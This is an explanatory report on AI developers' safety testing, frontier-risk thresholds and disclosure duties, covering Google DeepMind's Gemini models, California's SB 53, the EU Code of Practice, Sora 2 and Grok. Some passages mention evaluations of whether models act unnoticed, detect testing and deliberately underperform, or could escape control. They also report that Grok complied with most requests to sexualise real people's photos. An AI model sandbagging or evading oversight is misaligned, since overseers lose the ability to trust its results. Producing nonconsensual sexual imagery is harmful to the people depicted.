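Suppose a team tests 20 versions of a model on the same 500 prompts, and every version would break the rules on 4% of prompts like these. On average a version will fail 20 times, but some will do better by luck. If the results vary independently, the best of the 20 will typically fail only about 12 times. The team picks that version and reports a failure rate of 2.4%, although the true rate is still 4%. This can happen without anyone cheating or training the model on the prompts. When assurance testers try the chosen version on 500 prompts that weren't used to choose it, they should find about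 20 failures.

Hidden prompts lose some of their value if testers use them repeatedly. Google DeepMind's assurance testers pass high-level findings back to the development team so that it can fix weaknesses such as poor handling of harmful images. But if the testers ran the same hidden set on 20 versions of a model and reported which did best, the team could overfit to that set without seeing a single prompt. The safest approach is to share only broad findings and regularly replace the prompts. Google DeepMind's card describes the sharing of broad findings but not how often the prompts change.

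A developer can do good testing before a release without publishing the results promptly. When Fortune (2025) asked about the missing model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a spokesperson said that the development and assurance tests had both come before the release.

### Red teamers and outside testers

Google's specialist red-teaming group, the Content Adversarial Red Team, completed more than 350 exercises in 2025. They covered text, audio, images, video and agents, which are AI systems that take actions for a user. The total doesn't measure how many serious problems the company found or how many of them it fixed before release.

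The testers vary by model. For Imagen 4, Google DeepMind used its specialists and recruited other internal participants. It also uses automated red teaming, which generates attacks on a scale that people can't match, but people are still useful for thinking of attacks that nobody has programmed.

Agents need a different kind of test because they can do harm through actions as well as words. Testing an agent on the real internet might expose other people to its mistakes, so Google has built a sandbox that imitates the online services an agent would use and includes current methods of attack. In February 2026, Google was also adding monitoring agents, which it calls "Buddy Agents", to record what the tested agent does and check whether it follows the rules. A separate Novel AI Testing team evaluates advanced agents and features that draw on a user's personal data.

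For Gemini 3, Google obtained assessments from outside groups including Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode, and gave the UK AI Security Institute early access. Google presents this as validation that its models follow its safety practices. Its *Progress Report* names the groups but doesn't give their findings, so readers can't tell from it whether any of them disagreed with the company.

### Gemini 2.5 Flash: released with worse safety scores

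In spring 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast and relatively cheap model, had done worse than Gemini 2.0 Flash on two safety tests. TechCrunch drew attention to the figures in May. The new model scored 4.1 percentage points worse on text-to-text safety, which measures how often a model breaks Google's content rules when answering a written prompt, and 9.6 points worse on image-to-text safety, which uses prompts containing an image.

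Both tests were automated. In such a test, one program sends a fixed set of prompts to the old and new models, and a second program, the grader, checks the answers against the content rules. The reported change is the difference between the percentages of answers it flags for each model. Automation makes it practical to test many versions during training, but the grader makes mistakes.

Google attributed part of the decline to false positives, acceptable answers that the grader flagged as violations. In a made-up example, the grader flags 50 of the old model's answers to 1,000 image prompts and 146 of the new model's, a rise of 9.6 points. If half the flags are wrong for each model, true violations rise from 25 to 73, or 4.8 points. False positives would then halve the decline but not remove it. They could explain the whole change only if the grader were much more likely to misjudge the new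 model's answers than the old model's.

Google acknowledged that Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes produced forbidden content when a user explicitly asked for it. The model had become better at following instructions, including some that it should have refused. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, told TechCrunch that this trade-off was a reason for more transparency in testing. Google had given few details about the violations, so independent analysts could not judge how serious they were.

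The model was in preview at the time, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* later described it as generally available. A decline like this does not automatically stop a release, because the published scores come from development tests, while the release decision draws on the assurance results. The company can also add filters around the model or judge that the extra violations are minor. These are legitimate reasons to proceed, but only someone who has seen the assurance results and the flagged answers can tell whether they justified this release.

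The scores for Deep Think, released that August, show a more mixed pattern. Google DeepMind compared it with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Automated test | Change in percentage points | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Text prompts | −16.3 | Fewer violations |
| Prompts in several languages | −1.0 | Slightly fewer violations |
| Image prompts | +2.1 | More violations, which Google DeepMind calls "non egregious" |
| Tone of refusals | +16.3 | Better tone |
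| Following instructions while remaining safe | −9.9 | Worse, mainly because it sometimes refused harmless requests |

Deep Think became much safer with text and slightly less safe with images. A single average across the safety tests would have hidden that difference. Its instruction score also dropped, so some of the improvement with text may have come from refusing too much, the opposite of the problem with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

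The table has no row for audio or video, which is a large gap because Deep Think accepts both. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on the model family, states that Gemini 2.5 Pro can process up to three hours of video, which could easily contain a harmful instruction or image. Google DeepMind notes that it listed only some of its internal tests, so it may have tested audio and video without publishing the results.

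Readers can't add these changes together to track safety from one generation to the next. Google DeepMind had improved its automated tests by the time it assessed Deep Think, and it warns that the results are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. The public would need results from a fixed test that the company repeats on every model to see a long-term trend.

Google DeepMind reports that the Gemini 2.5 models continued to meet or exceed its required launch scores for child safety. For content policies in general, it reports only that Deep Think did at least as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro in the assurance tests.

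### Early warnings of dangerous abilities

Google DeepMind handles the risk of severe harm separately, under its Frontier Safety Framework. The current version, 3.1, dates from April 2026. It covers the misuse of models for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation, as well as models that could automate AI research or escape human control.

The company's main capability thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels. To set one, staff work out the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then identify the minimum set of abilities it would need. This involves a lot of judgement. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* says the company drew on published research, case studies, expert surveys and its own staff to build its weapons scenarios. It calls the resulting harm estimates highly uncertain, because there is so little historical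 evidence, but useful for deciding which scenarios deserve most attention.

In April 2026 Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels, which it sets lower than its existing capability levels to catch significant risks before they become severe. They apply to weapons, AI research and loss of control, but not yet to cyberattacks or manipulation.

Testers use what the company calls early warning evaluations to estimate how close a model is to a critical level. For each critical level, the company also sets an alert threshold, intended to give warning before a model reaches that level. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) ties this threshold to the next full assessment, because a model could otherwise pass one assessment and cross the critical level before the next.

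For example, suppose a score of 80% on some test would indicate a critical level, and scores usually rise by no more than 15 points between assessments. An alert at 65% would then give enough warning. If progress sped up to 25 points between assessments, Google DeepMind would need to lower the alert to 55% or test more often, both of which the framework provides for. The company can also draw on expert opinion and other evidence in setting an alert, so a real alert threshold may not be a single score.

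When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company investigates how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which usually involves more safeguards. If staff conclude that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, they can raise the threshold instead. This is reasonable if a test has become too easy, because an alert that is always triggered is of little use. However, it also means that the threshold's value depends on how carefully the company reviews the evidence before raising it.

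#### Deep Think's results

Google DeepMind found that Deep Think had enough technical knowledge in some scenarios to reach the alert threshold for biological and other weapons. Google DeepMind needed more study to decide whether the model had reached the critical level, at which a model could significantly help someone with few resources to cause mass casualties.

Testers mainly used multiple-choice and open-ended questions. The multiple-choice questions covered knowledge that an attacker would need but that would not be enough for an attack. Experts judged whether answers to the open-ended questions were accurate, complete and practical. Deep Think scored higher than the next best earlier Gemini model on all the multiple-choice benchmarks shown, and often gave more detailed answers to the open-ended questions. Google DeepMind's own open-ended tests did not specifically assess chemical weapons,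 although outside testers included chemistry in their work.

The company released the model before settling the question. It added safeguards such as monitoring and account restrictions, and relied on an internal safety case to conclude that these safeguards dealt with the risks it had found. It also withheld details of the scenarios to avoid helping attackers, which is sensible but leaves outsiders unable to check the safety case.

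The cyber tests also triggered an alert, as they had for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On exercises in which the model had to carry out attacks by itself, Deep Think solved 73 of 76 easy challenges, all 13 medium ones and 3 of 13 hard ones. The hard challenges were the most informative, because the model had little room left to improve on the others. On a separate test of key skills, it solved 6 of 8 easy challenges, 17 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached either of the company's critical levels for cyberattacks, and continued testing more frequently than usual.

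Deep Think scored an average of 0.96 on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which a score of 1 matches an expert's reference solution. Scoring close to an expert on set tasks does not show that it could do an AI researcher's whole job. It also solved 3 of 11 challenges that tested its understanding of its own situation, and 1 of 4 that tested whether it could act without being noticed. Google DeepMind judged that it had not reached the critical levels in these areas.

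#### What counts as acceptable risk

If a model reaches none of the levels in the framework, Google DeepMind treats the risk as acceptable. If it reaches one for misuse, the company must be satisfied that its safeguards have reduced the risk enough before releasing the model to outsiders. The company must also protect the model's weights adequately. For the more serious critical levels, staff write a safety case to inform the assessment.

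In April 2026 Google DeepMind raised its security standard for models with misuse risks. An outside summary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the new standard as an addition to one developed by RAND, a research organisation. The extra measures address threats from insiders and from well-resourced groups that are not governments.

The company may also consider what other developers have released. If a similarly capable model is already public with few safeguards, Google DeepMind reasons that releasing its own adds little risk. The argument has some merit, since an attacker who can use one model may gain little from a second. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all. Google DeepMind acknowledges part of this problem in the same framework, writing that some safeguards will protect society only if all the relevant organisations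 adopt similar ones.

Google DeepMind requires safeguards against misuse only when it releases a model outside the company. Safeguards against the risks of automated AI research and loss of control also apply to high-risk internal deployment. This difference makes sense if the company trusts its own staff more than outsiders, but it depends on good control over who can use an unreleased model. The company may skip the full assessment for a low-risk release to a small number of trusted testers if the appropriate governance body accepts the risk.

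A new version of a model does not always need a full assessment. Google DeepMind first checks whether the version has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better. If it does, staff ask whether the improvement could undermine their earlier reasons for accepting the risk. Another full assessment is necessary only if it could.

This shortcut matters because new versions arrive quickly. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates the card for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 21 July 2026, the card for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 13 August and the card for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 2 September. According to *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), the August model builds directly on the July one. Many small improvements could add up to a large one without any single step looking important. The framework guards against this by comparing each version with the last one that had a full assessment, rather than with the version just before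 it.

### Gemini 3 and Gemini 4

Google DeepMind published a separate threshold report for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, concluding that the model had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but none of the critical levels. Google also reported that Gemini 3 flattered users less, resisted prompt injections better and had stronger protection against cyber misuse.

Publishing a separate report lets Google DeepMind explain more than it can in a short model card, but it also spreads the evidence across several documents. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, for example, refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the evaluation approach and the model's known limitations. To learn how the newer model was tested, readers have to consult both cards and work out which parts of the older one still apply.

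Google announced Gemini 4 Argon around the start of October 2026, at first giving access only to security experts and selected partners. Ginzburg (2026), in a Hebrew report for the Israeli news site ynet, wrote that the model could find and repair security flaws, write code and carry out complex tasks by itself. Finding security flaws is useful to both defenders and attackers, so a restricted launch gives defenders some time to use the model before it becomes widely available.

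Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long, whereas the Gemini 2.5 cards had brief tables. For weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, it describes the scenarios of concern, how the model was assessed against the critical level, and what independent outside testers did. It also covers monitoring of the model's own behaviour and the Fairwind Program, a scheme for trusted users.

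For weapons, Google DeepMind also considered whether Argon detected that it was being tested and whether it deliberately underperformed. A low score is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could. Another part of the report covers cheating and overreach, such as a model following a task's literal wording in a way its user did not intend.

The company tested Argon's safeguards against misuse with coverage tests and with attempts to break through the protections. Both addressed cyberattacks and chemical and biological harm, and the coverage tests also included radiological and nuclear threats. The report spends about 11 pages assessing whether the model has reached the critical level for manipulation, but it has no matching section on safeguards against manipulation. Its safeguard evidence is therefore more useful for judging whether Argon will refuse to help with an attack than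 for judging whether the company can stop someone using it to manipulate people.

Google DeepMind also examined whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. It found no significant speed-up in the process from start to finish. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved.

Google DeepMind's own experience is in some ways better evidence than a test of whether its models could dangerously speed up AI research. The company reasons that no outsider is likely to put much more effort into using its models for this research than it does itself, so a dangerous speed-up should show in its own progress. But outsiders have to rely on the company's account.

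Google released another model in the family, Gemini 4 Carbon, to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 10 November 2026, as Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*. Nearly two weeks later, on 23 November, Google DeepMind's list of model cards included Carbon's restricted predecessor, Argon, but not Carbon, so readers could not find Carbon's safety results there.

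## Gemini 2.5 Pro's late safety report and the duty to publish

Google had already been criticised in 2025 over a missing model card. On 25 March it made Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet, free for everyone, but it published nothing about the model's safety tests for another three weeks. Google said it had done the tests before the release, and critics replied that it had also promised to report on them. At the time, developers had made only voluntary pledges to publish. A California law and the European Union's AI Act now apply as well.

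### From "experimental" release to open letter

Google's first explanation, which its head of product for Gemini gave to TechCrunch on 3 April, was that the release was "experimental". This is according to the timeline in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* by PauseAI, an activist group that campaigns for a pause in AI development. A day earlier, a Google DeepMind spokesperson had told Fortune that model cards were "forthcoming". *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company did not say whether British or American government testers had examined the model. Google had given earlier Gemini models to the British testers.

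Google published the model card on 16 April, along with a "preview" version of the model that PauseAI describes as essentially the same as the experimental one. The card was six pages long and did not mention outside testers. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quoted Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, who called the card "meager". It lacked details of red teaming, for example. Google said it was "inaccurate" to suggest that it had gone back on its commitments, and promised a fuller report "once per model family". Bankston worried that this might leave out versions retrained for purposes such as cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original.

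On 28 April Google added a mention of "third party external testers" to the card but did not name them. A longer technical report followed in late June. PauseAI, which was organising a protest for 30 June, wrote that no report had named the testers or stated whether governments were involved.

In August, 60 UK lawmakers signed an open letter that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that they wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable. They also wanted it to name the government agencies and other outsiders that test each model, and to give the dates of the tests.

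Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments. It added that the UK AI Security Institute and other outsiders test its models, and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". This answered a question Fortune had asked in April, but the company did not say when the institute had tested the model or what the institute had found.

### What Google had promised in Seoul

Google was one of 16 companies that agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy in an online archive of AI policy, includes four passages that bear on the dispute:

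- The companies affirmed that they would "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use".
- Under Commitment I, they would assess a model's risks "before deploying that model or system" and consider outside evaluations "as appropriate".
- Under Commitment VII, they would provide "public transparency" on how they carried out the commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit.
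- Under Commitment VIII, they would explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" help to assess the risks.

PauseAI argues that Google broke the spirit of Commitment I and the wording of Commitment VIII. The first charge is weak because Commitment I concerns assessing risk, and Google said it had tested the model before release. Publishing the report late does not contradict that claim, but it left outsiders unable to check it.

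The charge under Commitment VIII is stronger, because the fact that Google ran its own tests does not show who else took part. In Google's defence, the text does not require a separate explanation for each model, so a general account of its practice might be enough. But reporters had asked directly about this model, and a yes or no probably would not have revealed a commercial secret.

None of the four passages sets a deadline, so Google could publish three weeks late without clearly breaking them. The text also does not define "deploying", so each company could decide whether an experimental release counted, a question the lawmakers' proposed definition would have settled.

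At the White House in July 2023, Google had made a more specific promise to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the state of the art at the time. The reports were to cover safety evaluations, significant limitations and the results of adversarial testing. Nolan and Kahn thought the promise almost certainly covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". A six-page card fits that promise poorly because it lacks details of red teaming, regardless of when it was published.

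### What readers lose when a report is late

Testing a model before release can protect people even if the results stay secret, provided the company acts on them. Publishing the results lets others judge whether it did. Bankston suggested that the card was thin because Google either had not finished its safety tests or had finished them and was holding back the results until the full release. Only the first would be a safety failure, while the second would be a lack of openness. Google's statement supports the second explanation, but readers could not check it.

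Readers also had no results to help them decide how far to trust the model. In March, for example, a company's security staff could not find out whether the version already public had triggered the cyberattack alert that Google later reported for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A duty to publish on release day also helps inside the company, because staff have to finish writing up the tests while managers can still delay the launch. Writing them up also makes gaps in the evidence easier to notice. But a same-day report still comes too late for outsiders to object before the release, and it can have as little detail as a late one. If Google had published its six pages on 25 March, that would have answered the complaint about timing but not Bankston's complaint about content.

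A developer can reasonably argue for delaying a safety report while a model is still changing, because a report on an early version may soon be out of date. This argument is much stronger for a trial with a few testers than for a free public release. Google was also making the Gemini 2.5 Pro preview widely available to American college students.

Other developers had similar lapses. OpenAI published the system card for its Deep Research model weeks after launch. It published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it considered the model "not a frontier model", as its reasoning models beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. Kahn and Nolan pointed out that OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, which had received a safety report. Like Google with "experimental", OpenAI justified publishing nothing with a label it had chosen for its own model.

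### The rules in California and the European Union

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a summary by the law firm Goodwin, describes it as the first law of its kind in the United States. According to a California State Senate press release, the bill would turn developers' voluntary commitments into law.

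SB 53 sets a deadline for publication, which the Seoul commitments did not. Under AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report covers basic facts such as the model's intended uses and the kinds of content it produces. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They can include all this in a system card.

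The law's definitions leave developers less room to pick convenient labels. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning, whatever its rank on benchmarks. Deploying a model means making it available to others for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Google would have found it difficult to argue that an "experimental" release was a form of evaluation when the service was free and open to everyone.

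Developers still have some discretion under SB 53. Each large developer explains in its own safety framework how it decides that a model is "substantially modified". It can also redact trade secrets and security details from its reports, though it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. The required risk summaries cover only catastrophic risks. The developer of an image generator must list images among the model's outputs, but the law does not require it to publish how often the model produces sexual images of real people.

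In the EU, the main reporting rules are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) describes the Code as a voluntary tool that developers can use to show they comply with the AI Act. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may choose another method, but they cannot opt out of the Act. The Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission's enforcement powers took effect a year later.

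| | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| For the public | A safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | Summaries of the framework and model report, if needed to assess or reduce severe risks |
| For the government | Summaries of risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | The full model report, with redactions only where national security law requires them |
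| Deadline for the model report | On or before release | On or before release, with a possible extension of 15 business days |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

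The EU's AI Office receives much more information than the public. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires developers to give the office their reasons for accepting the risks and explain how they decided to proceed. They must also supply all relevant test results, with at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each test. Developers who sign the Code agree to test with the kinds of content relevant to the risk, so text tests alone may not be enough for a model that accepts speech or images.

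A developer can use the 15-day extension only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and the developer immediately sends an interim report with its reasons for accepting the risks. Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro 16 business days after the public release. The AI Office could therefore still accept its own copy of a report almost that late, as long as it had received the interim report at the start.

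Neither set of rules gives the UK lawmakers everything they asked for. California requires large developers to publish how much outside evaluators were involved, but not their names or the dates of their tests. The EU's AI Office should learn more about the evaluators, but developers can leave those details out of their public summaries.

The penalties also differ greatly for large companies. A $1 million fine under California's SB 53 is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company covered by the law's rules for large developers, and far less for Google. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that falsely claimed to have finished its catastrophic-risk tests before a release could now be penalised for that claim.

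### OpenAI's legal framework

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to serve as both the safety framework required by SB 53 and the public summary required by the EU Code. The company keeps a separate Preparedness Framework for its own approach, which can go beyond the law. OpenAI OpCo is responsible for compliance in California, and OpenAI Ireland for compliance in the EU.

For each covered model, OpenAI writes a report that counts as a model report in the EU and a transparency report in California. It also says it publishes details of its risk assessments in system cards or other reports when a model launches. Every six months, it decides whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It will consider an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts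 as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code.

These exceptions closely follow the Code's, but OpenAI's wording about changes to the model is looser. The Code covers changes in capabilities, in propensities (how the model tends to behave) and in affordances (what its tools and surroundings allow it to do), while OpenAI mentions only material changes in capabilities. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 made the model more flattering without necessarily making it more capable, and OpenAI's six-monthly check might miss a similar change in a behaviour that did pose a severe risk. As a further safeguard, OpenAI promises to update a report whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds.

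Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework. This makes its promises more credible but also gives it a reason to promise less. For example, OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts, so it could comply with that sentence without consulting anyone.

### How the Safety Index grades disclosure

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies in six areas. For information sharing, Anthropic received a B+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a B−. Meta received a D+, and the other five companies received a D or D−. Information sharing was the best area for each of the top three companies. Overall, Anthropic received a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C.

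Institute staff collected public documents up to 3 June 2026 and sent each of the nine companies a 35-question survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best against fixed standards, and the institute averaged their grades. The individual indicators had no set weights, so the grades reflect informed judgement, and readers can't tell from a grade exactly which practice raised or lowered it.

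None of the ten indicators for information sharing measures whether a company publishes its safety report on release day, so a company could publish every report three weeks late and still score well on all ten. The indicators cover whether a company publishes its models' standing instructions and intended behaviour, and Google DeepMind publishes neither. Others record whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it signed the EU Code, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed and Meta declined to sign. Google's entry on the Seoul commitments records that it signed them and published a safety framework, but doesn't mention the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

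The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and must assume official reports are truthful. It also has trouble distinguishing a company with poor safety practices from one that discloses little. The index is therefore useful for comparing what companies disclose, but a B for disclosure does not mean the disclosed tests were good.

The same edition reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier pledges to pause development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement. Legal deadlines should be harder to abandon, but someone has to check that companies meet them.

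### Whether newer reports arrive on time

Google's publication record still has gaps. For instance, Gemini 4 Carbon was missing from Google DeepMind's list of model cards nearly two weeks after its release.

The missing entry does not prove that Google broke California's SB 53. The law allows a developer to publish the required information in a larger document, and Google DeepMind has published a long report on the related model Gemini 4 Argon. Whether Carbon needed its own report depends partly on how much it differs from Argon and how much computing power Google used to train it. But someone who checked the list to find out how Google had tested Carbon would have found no report there, much like a user looking for one on Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025.

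## Sora 2 and Grok: models that make images and video

A safety report covers only the harms its developer chose to test, even when it is published on time. OpenAI published one for Sora 2, its video and audio generator, on 30 September 2025, and within weeks it had to change its rules on dead public figures and copyrighted characters. Three months later, people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to post large numbers of sexualised pictures of real people, including children, on the social network X. In both launches, the main danger came from the images and video the model produced, and much depended on whose face users could put in them.

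### How OpenAI filtered Sora 2

Sora 2 turned a written description into a video with matching sound. OpenAI offered it on a website and in an iPhone app, where users scrolled through a feed of each other's videos.

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes filters that ran before and after the model generated a video. Classifiers first checked the text and any images in the prompt, and could stop the job before generation began. After generation, the system checked the video's frames, a transcript of its audio and a written description of the scene. Some classifiers looked for child sexual abuse material. A "reasoning monitor", a multimodal model that OpenAI trained to apply its content policies, could also block the finished video.

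The later check matters because a video model fills in whatever the user leaves out, so a harmless-looking prompt can still produce a forbidden video. Checking several kinds of output also helps, because some violations appear in only one of them. If a man at a desk calls for violence, every frame may look innocent, and only the transcript will show the violation. A silent beating will appear only in the frames. A transcript does not show whose voice is speaking, though, which is why OpenAI needed a separate voice check for GPT-4o.

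Outside red teamers tried to make the system produce sexual content, extremism, self-harm, violence, political persuasion and other forbidden material. They also tested the rules about young people and real people's likenesses. OpenAI used their findings to adjust its prompt filters, blocklists and classifier thresholds.

OpenAI then turned thousands of the red teamers' prompts into an automated test. Staff ran the prompts through a helpful-only version of the model, so that there would be harmful videos to catch, and measured how well the filters told harmful results from harmless ones. The company published the share of harmful content blocked and the share of harmless content let through. The table instead gives the share of each that the filters got wrong.

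| Category | Harmful content missed | Harmless content wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Adult sexual content, no real person's likeness | 3.96% | 3.80% |
| Adult sexual content using someone's likeness | 1.60% | 2.40% |
| Self-harm | 0.30% | 5.40% |
| Violence and gore | 4.90% | 3.00% |
| Forbidden political persuasion | 4.48% | 1.33% |
| Extremism and hate | 3.18% | 0.89% |

A stricter filter usually misses less harmful content but wrongly blocks more harmless content. Self-harm had the lowest rate of misses and the highest rate of wrongful blocks, so OpenAI probably set its strictest threshold there. Both rates were lower for sexual content using a real person's likeness than for sexual content without one. A stricter threshold alone would not lower both, but OpenAI ran extra classifiers on videos of real people, which may explain the difference.

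These rates cover only the check on finished videos. The prompt filter would have stopped some harmful requests earlier, so the whole system probably missed less than the table suggests. It is hard to say how much less, because a prompt disguised well enough to get past the first filter may also produce a video that is hard for the second to classify. OpenAI published no separate rate for the prompt filter. It also did not give the number of prompts in each category, so readers can't calculate margins of error. The table has no row for child sexual abuse material, fraud, or fakes of real people that involve no nudity.

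### Whose likeness a user could borrow

OpenAI used product restrictions as well as filters to protect real people. At launch, Sora 2 blocked videos of real people unless they had opted in through "cameo", a feature that let users create a realistic digital version of themselves and control its use. It also blocked written requests for public figures. Users could not upload videos, or photographs showing a realistic person, so there was no simple way to supply a colleague's face for a humiliating video. OpenAI also put a moving watermark on downloaded videos and limited early access to invited users.

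OpenAI later loosened its rule on photographs. *Creating with Sora safely* explains that users could make videos from pictures of family and friends if they attested that those people had consented. OpenAI applied stricter filters to these videos than to cameos, by then renamed "characters", and stricter ones still if anyone in the picture looked young. However, the assurance now came from the uploader instead of the person in the photograph, and the uploader could lie.

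### Dead celebrities and cartoon characters

Ubergizmo's *OpenAI discontinues Sora* (2026) reports that the app soon filled with deepfakes of celebrities, political leaders and historical figures despite the limits on public figures, and that families of the people depicted were among those who objected. The consent system had a gap because dead people can't opt in or out.

On 16 October 2025, OpenAI and the estate of Martin Luther King Jr. announced that, at the estate's request, the company had paused the generation of videos of King after some users made disrespectful ones. OpenAI said representatives of other public figures could also ask it to block those figures' likenesses, which left families to find out about the problem and complain.

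The rule on copyrighted characters changed even faster. When OpenAI launched Sora 2, studios had to opt out if they did not want their characters in users' videos. On 3 October Sam Altman promised rights holders more detailed control, closer to the opt-in rule for living people. Disney later agreed to license characters for Sora, with the first videos due in early 2026.

Testing could have revealed part of this in advance. A tester could have discovered in an afternoon that Sora 2 would make videos of King or a famous cartoon character. But an automated safety test checks a video against a rule, and none of the six published categories covered copyright or the dignity of the dead, so an insulting video of King could have passed all six. A trial in which people used the app as the public would, with estates and studios among the reviewers, would have been much more likely to raise the issue.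 OpenAI hardly needed a test to foresee the copyright problem, since asking studios to opt out suggests it already expected users to make videos of their characters.

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it was closing Sora, which has been unavailable since 26 April, according to a notice in OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly*. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gave 24 September as the closing date for the API. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is shutting down Sora, its powerful AI video app* relayed a report that the Disney deal was also cancelled.

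OpenAI did not present the closure as a safety measure. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that Sora was using a lot of computing power while the company was trying to narrow its focus. A spokesperson told Engadget (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, 2026) that the research team would continue to work on simulating the world to help advance robotics.

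### How Grok came to alter strangers' photographs

Grok has a public account on X, which xAI owned at the time. Users can mention the account in a post, and it replies publicly. In December 2025 xAI merged its image-editing tools into X, so that anyone with an account could have Grok alter a picture and post the result publicly. Users could do this with photographs of other people without their consent.

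X's existing defences did not suit the new feature. In *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin explain that X typically found child sexual abuse material by comparing images with a database of known illegal ones. A picture that Grok had just made would not be in the database.

Sexualised edits spread in late December, and use of the feature rose sharply on the 31st, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted 311,762 images from Grok's account in the previous nine days and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, a fourteenfold rise.

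Siddiqui and colleagues report that X's safety teams repeatedly warned management that its AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. The safety staff also struggled to find out which team at xAI to contact. In June 2025, a post on X about Grok altering photographs of women to make sexual images drew more than 27 million views. One person who worked on the image generator had often seen such requests since the spring, and estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of them. This is one worker's impression, not a measured rate, but even a far lower rate would have been a reason to stop the tool from altering other people's photographs.

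xAI had meanwhile become more permissive about sexual material in general. It had at first told staff on several teams to skip such content when labelling data, so that the model would not learn to produce it, and by summer 2025 it had relaxed that rule. Some workers said they had come across AI-generated child sexual abuse material in their reviews, according to Business Insider's *Behind Grok's sexy settings, workers review explicit and disturbing content*. Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford University, told the outlet that a company without a hard line against unpleasant content has more grey areas to deal with. A filter that blocks all nudity only has to recognise nudity. One that permits invented adults must also judge whether the person is real and whether they are old enough, and it will sometimes get both wrong.

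### Counting the pictures

Three groups estimated how much of Grok's output was sexualised. Conger and colleagues, writing for the New York Times, used one AI model to find pictures containing women and another to judge whether the pictures were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit, drew a random sample and used AI to help classify it. AI Forensics looked at posts that mentioned Grok, according to Computer Weekly.

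| Group | What it examined | What it found |
|---|---|---|
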